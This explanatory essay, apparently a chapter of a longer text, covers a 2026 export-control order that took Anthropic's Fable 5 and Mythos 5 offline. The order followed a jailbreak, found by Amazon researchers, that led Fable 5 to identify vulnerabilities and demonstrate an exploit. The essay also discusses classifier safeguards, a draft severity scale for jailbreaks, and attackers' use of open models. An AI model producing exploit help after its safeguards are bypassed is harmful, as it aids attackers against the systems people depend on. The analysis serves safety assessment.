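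On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, the company disabled both models for everyone. Stan (2026), in *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes this as apparently the first time Washington had forced a commercial AI product offline. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, considers it an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI companies to consider whether they need to establish their users' nationality.

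### The dispute over the reported bypass

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, not Pliny's screenshots. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had found a way past the safeguards that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic replied that this gave attackers nothing new. In its tests, Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and other less capable models also found the flaws. It asked eight other models, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, to produce the exploit demonstration, and all eight did. It also objected that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, no leading developer could release anything. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but said they should do so through a transparent legal process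 based on technical facts.

The comparison with other models is strong evidence that these particular outputs weren't dangerous, but weaker evidence that the bypass wasn't, because a method that unlocks something trivial might also unlock something serious. Anthropic maintains that the technique exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos 5 apart. That claim matters more than the comparison with the eight models, but outsiders can't check it without the Amazon report.

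The government's reasoning is harder to assess. The directive cited national security authorities but, by Anthropic's account, gave no details of the concern, and the company had received only verbal evidence by 12 June. Still, an official who learned of a hole in Fable 5's safeguards three days after launch, and didn't know how far it went, might reasonably have wanted the model withdrawn until somebody found out. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people, and only safeguards separate Fable 5 from those abilities. This argument supports a short pause, but it weakens once testing has shown the hole to be narrow.

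About 100 cybersecurity leaders asked the government to reverse the order, according to *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders* (Stan, 2026). They argued that it took a tool away from people who protect computer systems, while the Chinese company Zhipu AI filled the gap with its model GLM-5.2. American export controls can't withdraw GLM-5.2 because it is a foreign model.

### A new classifier and the model's return

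The government allowed Mythos 5 back for a set of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 became publicly available again on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that Anthropic no longer needed an export licence. In exchange, the company agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity to the government and contribute to standards for later models, according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) calls the result a "fragile truce".

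Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time. The company adds that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, examined the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it doesn't show how hard it would be to find a similar one that works. After OpenAI's 2023 update, rewording was enough to make some of the old prompts work again.

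When the new classifier blocks a request, the request goes to Opus 4.8 instead, one of the models that Anthropic found could produce the same output. Blocking the technique on Fable 5 therefore does little to keep that output from anyone. The block is useful because it keeps people further from the capabilities that only Fable 5 has.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches nothing dangerous. It calls this distance between the boundary and dangerous content a *safety margin*. Fable 5 launched with a larger margin than any earlier model, and the new classifier flags even more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The Stack's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists these tighter safeguards and how anyone would assess the next jailbreak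 among the questions that the settlement left open.

After the return, Anthropic published the categories that the cybersecurity classifiers are meant to distinguish.

| Category | Example | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Testing a client's defences by attacking them | Block until Anthropic can better verify who is asking |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a margin |
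| Benign use | Debugging | Allow, apart from false alarms |

The espionage campaign shows why the case in the second row is difficult. A real tester and a spy posing as one send the same request, so the classifiers block both, and the real tester loses a useful tool.

The list also seems to conflict with part of Anthropic's account of the Amazon report. The company described the unlocked behaviour as routine defensive work within the safety margin. That description fits identifying vulnerabilities, which other models could also find. But one output demonstrated an exploit, and the list classes exploit development as high-risk dual use. By Anthropic's own categories, that output seems to have gone beyond the margin, even though it gave an attacker no advantage over using another model.

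### A draft scale for severity

The parties had no agreed way to describe how serious the Amazon finding was. Anthropic therefore published an early draft of a scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

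Four scores determine the level. The restaurant's assistant can illustrate them if we treat the sauce recipe as a dangerous capability and assume that someone has found a wording that reveals it.

| Score | What it measures | Low in the sauce case | High in the sauce case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | The label on the bottle already gives the recipe | Professional chefs have failed to work it out |
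| Breadth | How many different tasks the same technique unlocks | It reveals only this sauce | It reveals every recipe in the kitchen |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with models the attacker needs, once they know the technique | It takes many retries and careful prompting | It works on the first try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could get hold of the technique | A trusted tester found it after months and kept it confidential | It is on a public forum |

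If the label gives the recipe, capability gain is zero, so the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, even if the jailbreak works every time and thousands of people have shared it. If the recipe is secret, the assessor scores all four rows, and the total sets an initial level. Assessors may raise that level if the total seems to understate the danger, for instance because the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

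Separating capability gain from ease of weaponisation is useful because the two involve different skills. A jailbreak might give expert-level help with hacking but require great skill with language models, or it might be easy to use but give little help. Capability gain is also lower if a jailbroken model produces many answers and only an expert could tell which of them work, because the attacker still needs that expertise. Taking answer quality into account should discourage people from treating a missing refusal as a serious breach, which was the main fault of keyword judges.

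Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw then would have been serious if no other tool could find it. The same output today would be CJS-0, since every scanner detects the flaw. A jailbreak can therefore become less severe as other tools improve, even without better safeguards.

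By this rule, the Amazon finding would apparently rate CJS-0, because eight other models could match its most serious output. The rule is sensible, since a jailbreak that provides nothing new does little direct harm. However, the company whose model was recalled wrote the draft, although Amazon is also one of the partners.

Stopping at zero is a more doubtful choice, because nobody then has to score breadth, which would show whether the technique also reaches something worse. A tester who tried the sauce wording only on the recipe printed on the label would report CJS-0, even though the same wording might also get the restaurant's secret recipes. An assessor could avoid this by trying the technique on harder targets before scoring capability gain. A rule requiring that would have been useful in June, when the government and Anthropic disagreed about how significant a single demonstration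 was.

### Whether attackers need jailbreaks

An attacker can also choose a model that doesn't refuse. This was already possible in 2023, when Dolly, an early open model tested by Shen and colleagues, answered prohibited questions 85.7% of the time without a jailbreak prompt. Dolly was too weak to help a serious criminal much, but newer open-weight models are far more capable. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that they are approaching the cyber abilities of the leading closed models, and that underground markets sell custom models, jailbroken models and hacking services.

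In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency attributes the lower cost of attacks largely to widely available hacking frameworks, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". These frameworks, which security testers originally developed for red teaming, are programs that let a model carry out an attack through tools.

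Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer avoids the provider's safeguards entirely and can remove the model's refusals through further training. A customer of an illegal reseller still uses a guarded model and may still need a jailbreak, but the provider sees the reseller's account instead of the customer's, which makes bans less effective. Stolen access has a similar effect. In one case that Anthropic reported in September 2026, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

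The agency does not report how many attackers use open models, resold access or jailbreaks, so its account does not show which matters most. It does suggest that many attackers need nothing exceptional. None of the weaknesses they exploited was new, and the agency believes that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. The frameworks let attackers work faster, more cheaply and more persistently. They also made attacks easy to notice, although the agency warns that future versions may be stealthier.

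For an attack of this kind, jailbreaking a leading model is often not worth the effort. A jailbreak is most valuable when the guarded model can do something that no freely available model can, such as finding flaws that only top experts would otherwise find. Safeguards on a model like Fable 5 restrict access to such capabilities, but once an open-weight model can do the same work, an attacker can use that instead, and the guarded model's developer cannot prevent this.
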